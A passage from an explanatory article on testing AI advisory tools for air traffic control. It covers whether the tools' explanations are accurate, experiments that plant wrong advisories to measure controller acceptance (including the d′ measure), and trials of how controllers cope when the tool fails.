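| Right moment | Time left before the latest safe start, once the controller has understood | How much spare time is enough |
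| Trade-offs | Ask the controller which cost decided the choice | Whether the software weighs the costs acceptably |
| Validity | Change the stated reason and see whether the proposal changes | What to conclude when several reasons would each have been enough |

EASA also classifies software that helps a person decide as Level 1 and software that acts automatically under human oversight as Level 2. An advisory that needs the controller's consent would therefore probably be Level 1, but it would move to Level 2 if it took effect automatically unless the controller vetoed it. A designer who made that change to raise acceptance could face different requirements.

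### Is the explanation true?

Keane and colleagues are preparing an *assurance case* for Project Bluebird's *digital twin*, a simulation of British airspace built from operational data. An assurance case is a structured argument in which evidence supports specific claims, which together support a general one. Here, the general claim is that the simulation is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, mainly training and testing AI agents. The last of the 11 main claims supporting it is that the agents can explain their plans with sufficient accuracy and fidelity.

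As evidence for that claim, the researchers propose to show experts each agent's planned path, the aircraft that influenced it and an imitation of the strips on which controllers note their plans. The experts would judge whether they would have considered the same aircraft relevant. The researchers expect to establish the validity of explanations through such assessments of planning. They don't yet claim to have assured the simulation, and they set no threshold for how accurate an explanation has to be.

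Expert agreement is the wrong measure of an explanation's accuracy, though. The controllers who spoke to Procter and colleagues objected that Hawk had marked TomJet as relevant, but the marking probably described an overcautious program accurately. They would have preferred an explanation that left TomJet out, even though it would have been less accurate.

A designer can test an explanation's accuracy directly by changing the traffic and running the program again. If the program turns A because of B, then removing B should remove the turn, and removing an unmarked aircraft should change nothing. Keane and colleagues mention counterfactual explanations, which take a similar form, but don't propose them as a check. If either of two aircraft would have been enough to cause the turn, removing just one makes no difference, so the designer has to remove both. Testing Falcon needs particular care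 because it plans for many aircraft at once, and removing one can alter several paths.

### Will controllers reject wrong advice?

No experiment on controllers described so far deliberately mixed wrong advisories with sound ones and counted how many of each they accepted. Pharmer and colleagues did this only with psychology students. For controllers, a designer could plant errors in about one advisory in ten, tell participants that the tool is imperfect without saying how often it fails, and leave them to run a full sector. For A and B, the errors might be:

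- Slow A to 450 knots, which leaves only 3.6 miles.
- Slow A to 432 knots, but two minutes too late.
- Climb A 1,000 feet, to a level meant for westbound traffic.
- Turn A right by 15 degrees, into the path of a third aircraft.

Each error should appear in two versions. In the first, the software suggests a bad manoeuvre but explains it correctly, so the screen shows the true passing distance of 3.6 miles and an attentive controller can catch the mistake. In the second, the software has the wrong speed for B and uses it in both the advisory and the explanation, so the screen shows a comfortable margin that doesn't exist. A good explanation should help in the first version but may do harm in the second, because a well-presented reason can persuade a controller to stop checking. The display should therefore also let the controller check the explanation against the raw traffic data.

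If twelve controllers each met ten wrong advisories and accepted none of the 120, the true rate of accepting wrong advisories would probably be below 2.5 percent. This assumes that the cases are independent, which they aren't entirely, since one careless controller could account for several errors.

To compare two displays, researchers can combine the two acceptance rates from the beginning of this section into a standard measure of how well people tell good from bad:

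d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Controllers who accept 90 percent of sound advisories and 10 percent of wrong ones have a d′ of 2.6. Those who accept 99 percent of sound advisories and 50 percent of wrong ones have a d′ of 2.3, which is only slightly lower, although they accept wrong advisories five times as often. So d′ is useful for choosing between displays, but the pass mark should apply to f, the proportion of wrong advisories accepted.

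Tests that plant wrong advisories will probably overestimate how often controllers would catch them at work. Seeing an error every few minutes gives a controller reason to stay alert, which a single error in a year of shifts may not. Researchers could plant errors more rarely in longer trials, or repeat the test with people who have used the tool for months.

### What happens when the tool fails?

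The controllers in the TAPAS trial took over successfully whenever the software malfunctioned. That is encouraging, but they had used the tool for only three days, and the researchers did not publish how long the controllers took or how heavy the traffic was.

A fuller test would include at least three kinds of failure: the tool goes blank, freezes with its last advice still displayed, or keeps running normally on faulty data. Researchers would record how long the controller took to notice the failure, switch the tool off and resolve any remaining conflicts. To pass, the controller would have to notice a frozen tool before the displayed advisory's latest safe start, which for the slow-down means within about a minute.

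IFATCA's *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025) calls for much of this from the controllers' perspective. It argues that controllers must be able to recognise failed or degraded equipment and need a way to disable automation when that happens. It also raises the same concern as the TAPAS controllers about losing manual skills.

A shutdown is obvious, but a tool that keeps giving plausible advice from old data doesn't alert its users to the problem. In August 2023, a British system that processes flight plans shut down after receiving one with two different waypoints of the same name. Staff had to process plans by hand, which was much slower, and airlines cancelled about 2,000 flights, but everyone knew the system had stopped and could reduce the traffic.

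Designers can build a reliability warning into a tool and test it without controllers. Keane and colleagues plan for their simulation to monitor whether live data are fresh and within the range it was built for, and to alert the agents when its predictions are no longer reliable. A tester could feed an advisory tool delayed radar positions or an aircraft type missing from its training data, and check that the advisories disappear.

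The amount of traffic matters most, because if a tool lets a sector take twice as many flights, as Chen and colleagues hope, a failure leaves the controller with twice the traffic anyone has handled unaided. The test therefore has to use the highest traffic the tool would permit, and controllers who have relied on it for some time. If they can't keep aircraft apart without it until neighbouring sectors stop sending more, the sector should accept fewer flights, however good the tool's advice is when it works.
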